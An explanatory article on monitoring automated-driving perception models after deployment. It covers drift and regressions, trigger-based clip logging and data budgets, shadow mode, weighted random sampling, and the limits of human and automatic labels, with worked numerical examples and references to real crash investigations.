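# Monitoring Machine-Learning Models on Vehicles After Deployment: Drift, Latency, Anomalies and the Safety Case

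## Why a model that passed its tests still has to be watched

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions. Much of that software is now made up of machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Perception models identify objects, lanes, signs and free space in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Developers test these models before release on recorded drives, in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The vehicles then drive for years, but the test results describe the roads, cars and software as they were when testing ended.

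### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a person is walking towards the road 50 metres ahead of a driverless car. The cameras record colour and shape, the lidar measures distance, and the radar measures speed, even through heavy rain or fog. The perception model combines these readings into one object, a pedestrian two metres from the car's lane who is walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second. A prediction model extends that movement and estimates that the person will reach the lane in about a second and a half. The planner compares paths the car could take and picks one on which the car slows down. Low-level controllers turn that path into brake pressure. The cycle repeats many times a second.

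Learned models can sit at every stage between the sensors and the brakes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's robotaxis use them. One model fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. Another, a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A third takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate layer checks each path before the car follows it, and this layer also uses AI, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

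Axios reports in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use "end-to-end" networks, which take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. Waymo, a competitor, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues point out in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that some end-to-end designs have no explicit perception step. An operator monitoring such a system has no list of objects to check and has to judge it mostly by how the car drives.

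A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how an error in one part of a driving system can cause errors in later parts. An Uber test vehicle with a human operator on board struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB, the US federal crash investigator, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. Because the classification kept changing, the system could not correctly predict her path, according to the investigators' report, quoted in Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed not to apply emergency braking if that would only make a crash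 less severe, and it relied on the operator to intervene, but she had been looking down.

The sensors detected her in time, and the failure lay in perception, prediction and a rule about braking. From the start, the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the failure had nothing to do with change after release.

In a more recent collision, perception seems to have worked. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to the investigation record of the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo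 Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that the NTSB's preliminary findings agree on the detection and the hard braking. In March 2026, investigators were still examining how such systems anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians. That question concerns prediction and planning, so even a perfect score for the perception model would not answer it.

### What a passed test covers

Every test result holds only for certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to drive. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to specify the ODD, including road types, speed limits, lighting and the other road users present.

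A model can still fail inside its operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the ODD from the part of it that a model has learned, using traffic signs as an example. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may never be learned if only a handful of training images contain it. The model may also fail to learn some other sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Test images from the same collection as the training images tend to have the same gaps, so the model can pass its tests without having learned these signs.

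### What changes after release

First, driving conditions change after a model is tested. New kinds of vehicle appear, road crews move lanes, and winter comes. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) distinguishes between winter conditions such as icy streets, ploughed roads, tyre tracks, light dustings, falling snow and slush. Some changes take only weeks. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared successive periods of real road-test data and found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that consistently slowed the test car. After the paper corrected for such differences, the first period's driving metrics came within 1% of those of the later periods, so much of the apparent change in performance came from changes in traffic and routes. The extra U-turns resulted from the testers' own choice of routes, so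 an operator who sees a shift should check its own dispatching before concluding that the city has changed.

The vehicle changes too. Lenses get dirty, cameras blur, and sensor mounts loosen and vibrate. Even small alignment errors can matter. A system might estimate a pedestrian's distance from where their feet meet the ground in the camera image. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and tips down by half a degree, and the software does not correct for it, a pedestrian at 40 metres appears to be at about 52 metres. A lidar that measures the distance separately would expose the error. Companies also change sensors deliberately. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras where the fifth had 29, and four lidars instead of five, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. A company that runs both generations gets different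 input from each, and a reading that is normal for one may be unusual for the other.

The third source of change is the software. An update can make the whole system worse even when each part passes its own tests. Suppose a new pedestrian detector scores higher than the old one but draws slightly larger boxes around people. The planner's safety margins were set for the old boxes, so the car starts to brake for people standing safely on the pavement.

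Drift, in the strict sense, is a lasting change after release in a model's inputs or in how well its outputs match the world, and the term covers only changes in the world and the vehicle. A software update that worsens performance is a regression. It may shift the planner's inputs just as drift would, so an alarm on those inputs doesn't show which one occurred. The date of the shift often does, because a regression begins when a vehicle installs the new version, whereas snow affects old and new versions alike. This is one reason to store the software version with every record. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, provides for an identification number for the approved software.

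### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify these shifts by which probabilities change. Here x is the model's input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer, such as "pedestrian". P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is the correct one, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be the correct one for a given input.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
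|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | A model trained on daytime images starts to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the images are darker. |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | Rental e-scooters arrive in a city. Each looks like the few in the training data, but now there are many. |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | A city turns an ordinary lane into a bus lane before anyone repaints it. The images are the same, but "free to drive" is now the wrong answer. |

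Real events often mix the three. The tilted camera changes the images, and it also changes what a given image implies about distance.

Covariate shift is the easiest kind of drift to notice because it shows in the inputs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested a detector on driving images from normal and bad conditions, without full labels for the bad ones. Given one image of each kind, the detector would rank the bad-weather image as more unusual about 83 times in 100. That may be good enough to notice that a whole fleet has driven into fog, but it is weak grounds for stopping one car over one image.

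Label shift can raise the overall error rate even when the model is no worse at detecting any class. Suppose a model misses 1% of pedestrians and 5% of scooter riders. If scooter riders go from 2% to 10% of the people on the road, the overall miss rate rises from 1.08% to 1.4%.

Such a shift can be corrected for, but the model may then answer less often. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure, using a benchmark of queries to a digital assistant. When 30% of the queries fell outside the topics the classifier knew, only 75.3% of its answers were right. Reweighting for the true mix of queries raised that to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the queries, and a car whose model declined that often would be stopped much of the time.

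Concept shift is the worst case for a monitor. If P(x) has not changed, even a perfect detector cannot find the shift from the inputs alone, so the operator needs fresh labels. Detection may be slow even with those labels. With 2,000 checks, the monitor in *Available Guardrails* detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. The figures for a driving fleet will differ, but its operator faces the same difficulty.

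### What the test results are for

Developers run the tests to support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has three layers. Here is a small piece of one, with invented numbers:

- Claim: within its ODD, the car stops for pedestrians in its path at speeds up to 30 mph.
- Argument: at 30 mph the car needs about 22 metres to stop, and the perception model detects pedestrians at 40 metres or more.
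- Evidence: in tests by day, by night and in rain, the model detected 99.9% of pedestrians at 40 metres.

The structure is older than driverless cars, and the UK's military aviation rule *RA1205 Issue 8* uses it for aircraft. It helps with monitoring because it shows what a change would break. A dirty lens undermines the evidence, while an update that makes the car slower to react lengthens the 22 metres and undermines the argument, even if detection is as good as before. The argument also has a gap that no test at 40 metres would find, since a child who steps out from behind a parked SUV may first become visible at ten metres. Engineers watch for these problems with safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a claim.

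Regulators increasingly want the safety case kept up to date. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted global rules that require manufacturers to monitor and report on real-world performance after deployment (UN News, 2026). A related draft, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, according to a notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Practice is behind the rules, and *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

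### Why nobody knows the right answer in time

In a test, people have already marked every pedestrian in every image. These marks are the ground truth, the best available record of what was there, and the model's score comes from comparing its output with them. On the road there are no marks to compare with, and a missed pedestrian usually leaves no trace in the output because the model lists only the objects it detects. Unless the car brakes late or hits someone, the log looks the same as if the pedestrian had not been there.

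An operator can produce the labels afterwards, but only for some of the data. Thirteen cameras, each taking ten images a second, record 468,000 images in an hour of driving. The vehicle must store and upload the images, someone must choose which ones to examine, and people or software must label them. By then, the fleet has driven for days or weeks with the same model.

Waymo, whose cars drive millions of miles a week, automates much of this work. A model it calls the Critic flags poor driving, and automatic labellers sort the data. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving system "risks 'grading its own homework'". A good Critic does not entirely remove that risk because, by Waymo's description, the Critic and the driving software both derive from the same underlying model. If that model has never learned to recognise some kind of object, the driving software may miss the object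 and the Critic may fail to flag the error.

### Who owns the car

How much an operator can find out and how fast it can act depend a good deal on who owns the vehicles. A robotaxi company owns its fleet, so it can keep full logs, bring a car into the depot to clean a lens or check a mount, and decide which software each car runs and where it drives. It can also communicate with a car on the road. Under the European Commission's rules, a remote operator may request that the ADS bring the vehicle to a safe stop but may not drive it.

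A manufacturer that sells cars has less control. It generally needs the owner's consent to collect detailed recordings and has to pay to send them over a mobile network, so it uploads only selected clips and summaries. Owners who consent may drive differently from those who refuse. Some owners put off software updates, and some have a windscreen replaced without getting the camera behind it realigned.

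These fleets instead offer a large volume of driving. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, while Waymo had about 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The miles are not equivalent, because most customer-owned cars have driver assistance, which under UN rules published on EUR-Lex may help the driver but never replace them. When the driver brakes, the manufacturer gets a useful hint that something may have gone wrong, but the driver may also have been nervous or wanted to make a turn. Once a person has taken over, the log can't show what the car would have done.

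## Choosing which signals to collect from the fleet

Because a car cannot count its own missed detections, an operator has to watch other signals. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, use the example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The safety engineers want the probability of a missed detection, but the detector's developers can offer only proxies, which are measurable quantities that tend to change when the miss rate does. They recommend looking for proxies both by working down from the hazard to signals that might reveal it and by working up from each component's known faults to their effect on the car. Every proxy misses some failures, so an operator needs several kinds.

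### Signals from the sensor to the street

The most basic signals describe the condition of the sensors: temperature, dropped camera frames, the share of lidar pulses that return, and dirt on a lens. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the robotaxi developer monitors safety-critical components continuously, and a reading outside set limits produces a fault code that can bring the car to a controlled stop. Checking calibration requires comparing sensors with each other. If the camera and the lidar place the same lamp posts half a degree apart on every street, one of them has probably moved. This comparison would miss a bent roof rack that shifted both sensors together. Sensor signals also look normal when the hardware works but the model has never learned to recognise the object in front of it.

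The next signals to collect are the model's outputs. An operator can count detected pedestrians per kilometre and record the distance at which each was first detected, along with the confidence score of every detection. Schubert and colleagues also suggest estimating uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose outputs differ more when the input is hard. They suggest recording time of day, weather and vehicle speed as well, because perception quality depends on all three. These figures take up little space, but they are ambiguous. A fall in pedestrians per kilometre may only mean that schools have closed for the summer, and an object the model does not report has no confidence score.

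Disagreement between sensors or models can expose an object that one of them missed. The lidar may return a person-sized cluster of points where the camera model reports empty pavement. Two camera models can also disagree. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Waymo's public dataset, in which a small detector found two nearby vehicles but missed a pedestrian at the side of the road, while a much larger detector from the same family found all three. Cars lack the computing power to run the most accurate models in real time, so an operator would usually run the larger one afterwards on uploaded images. The larger detector also drew a wrong box around a distant vehicle, so a disagreement does not show which model is right.

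The model's output can also be compared with the map. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the model detects none, the model may have missed the sign, a lorry may have hidden it, or the city may have removed it. If ten cars report the same mismatch in a day, a lorry is an unlikely explanation. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the sign is gone than it seems, because models trained on the same images tend to miss the same things.

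Perception software links detections from successive frames into tracks, one for each object. A track that flickers (there for four frames, gone for three, then back) suggests that the model barely recognises the object. A track that starts late is more useful, because the operator can look for the object in earlier frames of the recording. Suppose a cyclist first appears in the output at 15 metres on a straight, open road, and earlier images plainly show the same cyclist at 60 metres. The operator can then label the earlier frames as misses. This method doesn't help with objects that the model never detects, and it needs care near parked cars, where a track may start late because the person was hidden.

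Hard braking, takeovers by a safety driver and requests for remote assistance show that something affected the drive. They cover the whole driving system, so they can reveal a planning fault that no perception signal would show, but they don't identify the part that failed. They also depend heavily on where a car drives. The *Minimum Dataset Specification* from TRL, a UK transport research body, illustrates this with the Safety Score that Tesla gives to human drivers. One component divides the number of braking events above 0.3 g by the number above 0.1 g. A driver with 10 hard braking events out of 100 scores 10%. If rush-hour traffic adds 200 gentle ones, the score improves to 3.3%, although the driver still brakes hard 10 times.

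Takeovers, which the industry calls disengagements, have a similar weakness. Traffic Technology Today argues that people have relied on them too much as a proxy for safety, since the counts omit the scenario and the reason. TRL adds that companies train their safety drivers differently and test for different purposes, so comparisons between companies are unreliable. A car with nobody on board has no takeovers to count. Remote-assistance requests partly replace them, but the software sends a request when it detects an ambiguous situation, so mistakes it makes with high confidence produce none.

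The last group of signals comes from outside the car: crash reports, police citations and complaints. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a monitoring framework that TRL wrote for the UK's Department for Transport, includes other ways to detect events because the vehicle's own event capture has limits. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and she jumps back, the log may show nothing unusual, but she can report the incident to the company. Such reports are few, late and often vague about time and place, so they help only if the operator still has the recording.

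### From trigger to stored clip

The car records continuously but keeps little of the data, because nobody can tell in advance which moments of a drive will matter. It writes sensor data into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which the newest data overwrites the oldest. Meanwhile, software checks for triggers, which are conditions that mark a moment as worth keeping. When a trigger fires, the car copies a snippet from the buffer to permanent storage, for example the 20 seconds before the trigger and the 10 seconds after it. The car uploads the snippet when it has a connection, and the operator stores it with the software version, location, weather, lighting, sensor calibration and trigger name.

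Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026) built the trigger part of such a system, described in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*. Each trigger combines yes-or-no tests, such as "the detector finds a person" and "the count is above five". One program keeps a cache of the latest sensor and vehicle readings, and another runs the tests on it. If any trigger is true, a logger stores the cache with a list of the active triggers. Each trigger is a small configuration file that a language model can write from a plain-language request. An operator could therefore collect data on a new kind of event from the fleet without rewriting the vehicles' software.

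A trigger that runs too infrequently can miss short events. In one of the paper's examples, a trigger runs twice a second. A track that disappears for three frames at ten frames a second is gone for only 0.3 seconds, so a trigger that tests only the latest readings every half second could miss the gap.

*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rule-based triggers, which apply thresholds to raw signals, from semantic triggers, which respond to what is in the scene, and error-based triggers, which respond when behaviour departs from what was expected. The paper points out that most triggers that look for unusual data compare the road with a fixed picture of what was normal when the developers trained the model. After rental scooters arrive in a city, such a trigger may keep uploading clips of them long after the operator has enough. The paper proposes instead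 that the car keep a running summary of what the dataset already contains and choose clips that fill the gaps.

The threshold that triggers a crash recorder affects which crashes it captures. Under J3197, a data-logger standard from the engineering body SAE, a recording can start when forward speed changes by more than 0.5 mph within 20 milliseconds, or about 1.13 g. TRL objects that this threshold captures severe crashes but could miss lesser ones that still injure or kill. For low-speed automated shuttles, which travel at up to 20 mph, TRL suggests 0.5 g and advises checking that figure against normal driving so that routine trips do not set off the recorder.

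Even a trigger threshold of 0.5 g could miss a collision with a person. If a two-tonne vehicle hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 20 mph without braking and carries the person along, it slows by about 0.7 mph. Over a tenth of a second, that is a deceleration of about 0.33 g. TRL therefore recommends impact sensors behind the body panels. It also recommends triggers for emergency manoeuvres, sensor faults, departures from the operational design domain, doors that open while the vehicle is moving, emergency stops by passengers and objects that come too close.

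The length of the snippet also matters. J3197 keeps four annotated images a second from the five seconds before the trigger. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second recording would have missed the first detection.

### A data budget

Schafhalter and colleagues put a vehicle's sensor output at more than 8 gigabits (1 gigabyte) a second, so a one-minute ring buffer needs more than 60 gigabytes. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a figure of about 10 gigabytes a minute. The mobile network carries far less than either. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) drove around Minneapolis and measured the best upload speeds they could get from three carriers, which averaged 47, 71.8 and 77.7 megabits a second.

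The table uses the fastest of those averages. The first four data rates come from these papers, and the last assumes that each number takes four bytes.

| Data | Megabits a second | Time to upload one hour of it |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors, higher estimate | 8,000 | 103 hours |
| All sensors, lower estimate | 1,333 | 17 hours |
| One 128-beam lidar | 307 | 4 hours |
| One camera, streamed as video | 8 | 6 minutes |
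| 200 numbers, ten times a second | 0.064 | 3 seconds |

While driving, the car can therefore upload about 1% of its sensor data on the higher estimate of how much it produces, and about 6% on the lower one. On the higher estimate, a 30-second snippet from all sensors is 30 gigabytes and takes 51 minutes to send, so the car can send 11 in a ten-hour shift. Real conditions are often worse, because cars in the same area share the network. On a two-hour test drive by Schafhalter and colleagues, the connection fell to 0.8 megabits a second or less about 5% of the time, though they suspected a problem with their antenna.

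Health readings, object lists and confidence scores are small enough to send to an operator live. Most of the images and lidar points needed to find missed objects can't be uploaded until the car is parked.

Uploading all the lidar data while a car is parked is also impractical. Khalid, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Been There, Scanned That*, estimate that four lidars produce 22 terabytes in ten hours, which would take nearly 40 hours to upload over fast Wi-Fi. Storing this data for a fleet of 100 cars would cost more than $17 million a year. Because such cars drive the same streets repeatedly, they propose storing only the differences from earlier scans. This shrinks the data by a factor of 210 and would cut the upload to about 12 minutes. The rebuilt scans have an error of up to 15 centimetres, which is accurate enough for most scenes but could blur a small piece of debris or hide a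 slight misalignment of the lidar.

### Shadow mode

An operator can also create a signal by running a second model on the car. In shadow mode, the second model receives the same live data as the model in control, and the car records its outputs without acting on them. A trigger fires when the two models disagree, for instance when only the shadow model detects a pedestrian. When a human is driving, the driver's actions can serve as the comparison. If the driver brakes hard and the shadow model would have kept going, the car saves the clip. Motional uses shadow mode to see how new features respond to real-world data before deploying them more widely.

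Comparing a shadow model with the live one works best for perception, because the shadow model's output has no effect on what the cameras record next. Planning is harder to judge. If a shadow planner would brake at 3 metres per second squared while the live one holds its speed, after two seconds the real car is 6 metres ahead of where the shadow planner would have put it. By then, the shadow planner is responding to a situation that its own braking would have avoided, so the comparison is fair only for about the first second of each disagreement.

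Computing power also limits what a fleet can collect. According to Schafhalter and colleagues, a leading data-centre processor performs more than ten times as many operations a second as a typical chip for automated cars. A shadow model can use only the computing power that the live software leaves free. An operator may have to run it on only some cars, or on every tenth frame, so it finds disagreements only in that part of the driving.

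### Why triggered clips give the wrong rates

A trigger fires only when something in the vehicle sets it off. If the live model, the shadow model and the lidar software all miss a pedestrian, and the car passes without braking, no trigger fires and the ring buffer overwrites the evidence. Adding more triggers of the same kind doesn't help much. Nearly all the failures in the uploaded clips are therefore ones that some part of the system detected.

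They also give misleading trends. If the operator adds a new trigger in March, recorded misses may rise that month even if the model has not changed.

The remedy is to upload a small random sample as well. Software on the car draws a random number for each stretch of driving, regardless of what is in the scene, and keeps the clip if the number falls below a set limit. To estimate a rate, analysts weight each clip by the inverse of its selection probability, so a clip with a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 clips. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of clips with a miss is the sum of 1/π over the selected clips in which a labeller finds a miss, where π is the probability that the car would select that clip.

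Suppose a fleet records 100,000 ten-second clips in a week, and triggers fire in 1,000 of them. The operator uploads and labels those 1,000 and a random 1% of the rest.

| | Clips driven | Clips labelled | Clips with a miss | Weight | Estimated clips with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger fired | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| No trigger fired | 99,000 | 990 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,990 | 205 | | 700 |

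The estimated share of clips in which the model misses something is 20% from the triggered clips alone, 10.3% from all the labelled clips pooled without weights, and 0.7% with weights. The triggered clips overstate the rate nearly thirtyfold, yet they contain only 200 of an estimated 700 misses.

The estimate is rough because most of it comes from five clips. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.4%. Sampling 10% of the untriggered clips instead of 1% would narrow the interval to roughly 0.6% to 0.9%, but would require ten times as much uploading and labelling. An operator can also sample unevenly, taking 5% of clips at night and 1% by day, provided it weights the night clips by 20 and the day clips by 100. Triggers are still needed, because a random sample of this size will almost never contain a failure that occurs once in a million clips.

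The correction requires each clip's selection probability, so the car should store that probability with the clip. The correction also fails for clips that had no chance of being selected. For example, if cars discard queued clips when the connection is poor, the sample may contain no clips from tunnels and rural roads. The gap-filling method in *From Big Data to Fast Data* creates a related difficulty because a clip's chance of selection depends on everything the car collected before it. An operator that uses such a method would still need a separate random sample to estimate rates.

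### What operators disclose

Motional says it uses an internal tool called Command Center to show staff each car's fault notifications, health status, battery level and ride status. Each car has two recorders. One, in the airbag controller, records collision data but nothing specific to automated driving. The other records data from the automated system around collisions, emergency manoeuvres and disengagements. After each mission, Motional uploads all trip data to the cloud, where staff can analyse it "if needed". The company also tracks safety performance indicators and investigates when they cross their thresholds.

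The self-assessment does not give the thresholds, the recording rates, how long Motional keeps the data or how much of it anyone examines. Keeping all trip data means that Motional does not have to choose what to upload, but staff still have to choose which recordings to look at.

Other companies' disclosures are harder to compare. Waymo has described the Critic, its model for flagging poor driving. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, discusses the data needed to evaluate crash rates. Crash rates measure the outcome that matters most to the public, but they can't show that a detector is getting worse before anyone is hit. Schubert and colleagues report that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a "robot monitor" that keeps an overall assessment of hardware and software health, and that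 Waymo applies similar principles. They assume that such companies have a defined process for choosing their indicators but know of no public account of one.

TRL describes several signals used in Tesla's Safety Score, including collision warnings, hard braking, sharp turns and close following, and gives their thresholds. However, the score rates human drivers, and TRL notes that the turning component switches off when Autopilot is engaged. TRL's account shows what Tesla's cars can measure but gives little information about how the company monitors its own driving software.

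Some of this secrecy is for commercial reasons, but some of the data should stay private. Cameras record faces, number plates and passers-by who never agreed to be filmed, and a trip log can reveal where a passenger lives. Motional encrypts the data it transmits and limits access to sensitive data by role and business need. TRL calls for privacy by design even for records that contain only the position, movement and type of nearby objects.

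Each privacy protection removes some evidence. An object list is less intrusive than video, but it leaves out any object the model missed. Rounding locations to the nearest 100 metres makes it hard to check detections against the map. If an operator deletes recordings after 30 days, it cannot use them to investigate a complaint that arrives on day 40. Privately owned cars whose owners refuse to share recordings have a selection probability of zero.

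## Estimating accuracy when nobody has labelled the data

After an operator draws a random sample of clips, someone or something still has to establish what they show. People can label the recordings, a larger model can label them afterwards, or a second detector can serve as the comparison. A fourth method needs no labels for data collected in service and infers accuracy from the model's own confidence scores. The less a method costs, the more likely it is to give a high accuracy estimate for a model that has got worse.

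### Checking a sample by hand

In an audit, the operator picks random stretches of recording and labellers mark every pedestrian in them. Software then compares their labels with the model's output. The labellers have to work from the raw recordings, because a sample drawn from the model's detections contains no missed pedestrians.

The natural unit to count is a track, meaning one pedestrian followed for as long as they are in view. Suppose the operator counts a track as a miss if the model has not detected a plainly visible pedestrian by the time the car is 40 metres away. To estimate a miss rate p to within a margin d, the audit needs this many independent tracks:

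n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the miss rate is about 0.8% and the operator wants to know it to within 0.1 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.008 × 0.992 / 0.001², or about 30,500 tracks. At two minutes a track, that is roughly 1,000 hours of labelling. A margin of 0.2 points would need only 7,600 tracks, but the estimate could not distinguish a rate of 0.8% from one of 0.9%. A better model needs a larger sample for the same relative precision, about 307,000 tracks at a miss rate of 0.08%. An operator that wants separate figures for night, rain and children needs a full sample for each.

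The formula assumes that tracks are independent. Frames of the same pedestrian are not independent, because a model that misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss her again a tenth of a second later. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so estimating the share of frames with a miss to the same precision would take about 320,000 frames, showing 16,000 people. Tracks from one clip are also correlated, since they share glare or fog. With five pedestrians per clip and a correlation of 0.1, the audit needs about 42,700 tracks instead of 30,500.

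Human labels contain errors too. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in driving datasets, two of them public. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed travels 3 metres in that time. The labellers apparently fitted each box to whichever lidar points they chose, without allowing for when the sensor recorded them. These errors changed benchmark scores by more than a new method typically gains over the previous best. In an audit that matches boxes by distance, a misplaced label can make a correct detection count as both a miss and a false alarm.

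Small labelling errors can greatly distort the measured miss rate when the true rate is below 1%. If labellers wrongly record a miss in 0.5% of tracks, a true miss rate of 0.8% appears as 1.3%. A second labeller should check every apparent miss. Labellers should also work without seeing the model's boxes, because they can easily overlook a missing object when the scene already looks complete.

### Labelling with a larger model

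An offline model can label far more data than people can. It is larger than the model on the car and can also use frames recorded after the moment it is labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues list offline models as a component of modern driving-data pipelines, where the models label objects, lanes, traffic lights, signs and free space.

Waymo researchers published an influential design in 2021. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, described a lidar-only system that works in stages:

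1. A large detector combines five consecutive scans and processes them at ten different rotations.
2. A tracker links the detections of each object across the whole recording.
3. A simple classifier decides whether the object is moving.
4. For a stationary object, the system merges the lidar points from every frame, fits one box and copies it to all the frames. For a moving object, it refines the box in each frame using the frames before and after.

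Qi and colleagues scored the system by average precision, which rises towards 100 as a detector finds more of the labelled objects and reports fewer false ones. A detection counted as correct if the volume shared by its box and the labelled box was at least 70% of the volume the two boxes covered together. The system scored 84.5 on vehicles, compared with 74.6 for a single-frame version of its detector. They also asked three experienced labellers to relabel five recordings of about 20 seconds each. The labellers averaged 86.5 against the dataset's official labels, and the system scored 85.4. When the required overlap was 80%, the labellers scored 60.5 and the system 56.9, so even careful labellers often disagree about exactly where a vehicle is.

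That comparison covered vehicles but not pedestrians. At a busy intersection, the system missed people sitting down and objects that were mostly hidden. The researchers suggested that adding camera images might help.

Later frames help less with objects that are out of sight. *BeyondSight* (2026) found that the position labels generated for hidden objects were off by an average of 0.14 metres when the object had been hidden for up to two seconds, and by 1.11 metres at four to six seconds. In that longer range, a tenth of the labels were off by more than 3.2 metres. An audit that needs to know where a child was behind a parked van should treat such labels as estimates.

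Automatic labels also get worse when the setting differs from the labeller's training data. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection*, put lidars on a bicycle in Munich and labelled the recordings with a group of detectors trained on data from cars. Against human-checked labels, the automatic ones had a mean average precision (mAP) of 63.9 across object classes, with 79.6 for vehicles, 60.2 for cyclists and 51.7 for pedestrians. The main weakness was missed objects, especially cyclists. These scores may overstate the quality of the automatic labels, because the human checkers produced the reference labels by correcting them. The test also covered only 86 frames.

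The researchers then trained four detectors on the automatic labels, and all four scored higher than the labels, at 71.8 to 77.2. The labels were therefore useful for training, but they could mislead an operator who used them as ground truth for monitoring. Every cyclist that a detector found and the labels lacked would count as a false alarm, so an improved model could appear to have got worse.

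### When the car and the reference miss the same object

An operator can also compare the model with another detector that already runs on the car, such as one that uses lidar instead of cameras, and count the objects that the second detector reports but the model misses. This takes little extra work and can run on the whole fleet. People still have to check a sample of the disagreements, because when the lidar detector reports an object that isn't there, the comparison counts it as a miss by the camera model.

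Neither a lidar detector nor an offline labeller has to be perfect to serve as a reference. What matters is whether its misses coincide with those of the model under test. Let m be the share of pedestrians that the car's model misses, r the share that the reference misses, and b the share that both miss. Ignoring false alarms, the measured miss rate is:

(m − b) / (1 − r)

If the errors are independent, b equals m × r and the formula gives the true rate, m. If the errors overlap, the measured rate is too low. The figures below are invented.

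| Situation | Car's model misses | Reference misses | Both miss | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 1.00% |
| Overlapping errors | 1% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.41% |
| Same overlap, plus new scooter riders whom neither detects | 3% | 4% | 2.6% | 0.42% |

The true miss rate triples between the second row and the third, while the measured rate barely changes. No amount of extra data would correct this error, because more clips would only make the measured rate more precise.

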